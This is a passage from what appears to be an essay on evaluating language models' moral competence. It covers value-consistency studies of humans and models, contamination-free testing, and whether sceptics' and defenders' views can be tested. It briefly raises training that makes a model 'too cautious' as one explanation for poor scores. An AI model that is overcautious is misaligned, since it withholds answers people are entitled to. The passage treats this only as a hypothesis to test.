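A student in Moore and Gottlieb's class asked whether we could prove that humans are morally competent by the roadmap's standard. Many people would do badly on parts of it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study that compared answers to a questionnaire about abstract values with judgements of concrete cases, both for people and for two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The models' values accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements. People's values accounted for 17% to 38%, which is much better but would still fail a strict test of consistency.

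It is a double standard to treat one mistake as proof that a model understands nothing, but blame the same mistake in a person on tiredness. But it is fair to test models on unfamiliar questions, because they may have seen familiar ones in training. If two students score 90% on an exam and one had seen the questions beforehand, giving that student a new exam holds both to the same standard.

The new exam should still be one that the other student could pass. Zhu and Lazar made a similar complaint about *MoReBench*, which gave the models a different task from the one it gave the philosophers. Every test in the table that people can take should also include some human participants.

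There can be good reasons to demand more reliability, though not more understanding, from a model than from a person, especially before letting it help decide who gets an organ transplant. A model's blind spot could affect patients in every hospital that uses it, rather than just one surgeon's patients.

### Views that no result could change

For some sceptics, including Searle, no result in the table would matter. Harnad argues in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that no behavioural test can guarantee a mind, even one that covers everything a person can do with words and body. He adds that the explanation of how a machine passed wouldn't need to mention a mind. But under the other minds reply, we have no guarantee that our neighbours have minds either, and we still have good evidence that they do. Someone who wants evidence rather than a guarantee can therefore agree with Harnad and still use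 behavioural tests.

Other views settle the question by definition. If moral competence requires responsibility, as it does in the strong sense Freire and colleagues describe, then no advice, however good, will show that a model has it.

It is reasonable to hold a view that no experiment could support or undermine, provided there is a good argument for it. But if failing a test makes it less likely that a model understands, then passing has to make it more likely, as it did for Nadia. Someone who is certain that no program could understand anything therefore can't offer o1-mini's trouble with the five small kiwis as evidence, because they would have been just as certain if it had got the sum right.

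On the other side, a few defenders hold that understanding is just the ability to give good answers. If so, nothing that researchers find inside a model could count against it, and Block's table would understand promises. More often, defenders blame each failure on a badly written criterion, an awkward answer format, or training that made the model too cautious. Several of these explanations have turned out to be at least partly right, and they can be tested. If the format is to blame, scores should rise when researchers change it. If they don't, the defender should count the failure rather than look for another excuse. A sceptic who puts every success down to memory should likewise expect the model to do worse on cases written after its training ended, and should count its successes if it doesn't.

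The dispute about wording could be settled in a similar way. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* left open whether models have a settled policy that differences in wording partly obscure. Training a model to ignore rewording should help reveal such a policy if it exists, but if it doesn't, the paper holds, training the model's outputs can't fix the problem even in principle. Researchers could train a model on reworded versions of the chemical leak case and then test it on the elderly customer case, which it had not seen in training. If its answers in the new case no longer depended on the wording but still depended on the size of the fee, that would be hard to explain without a settled policy.
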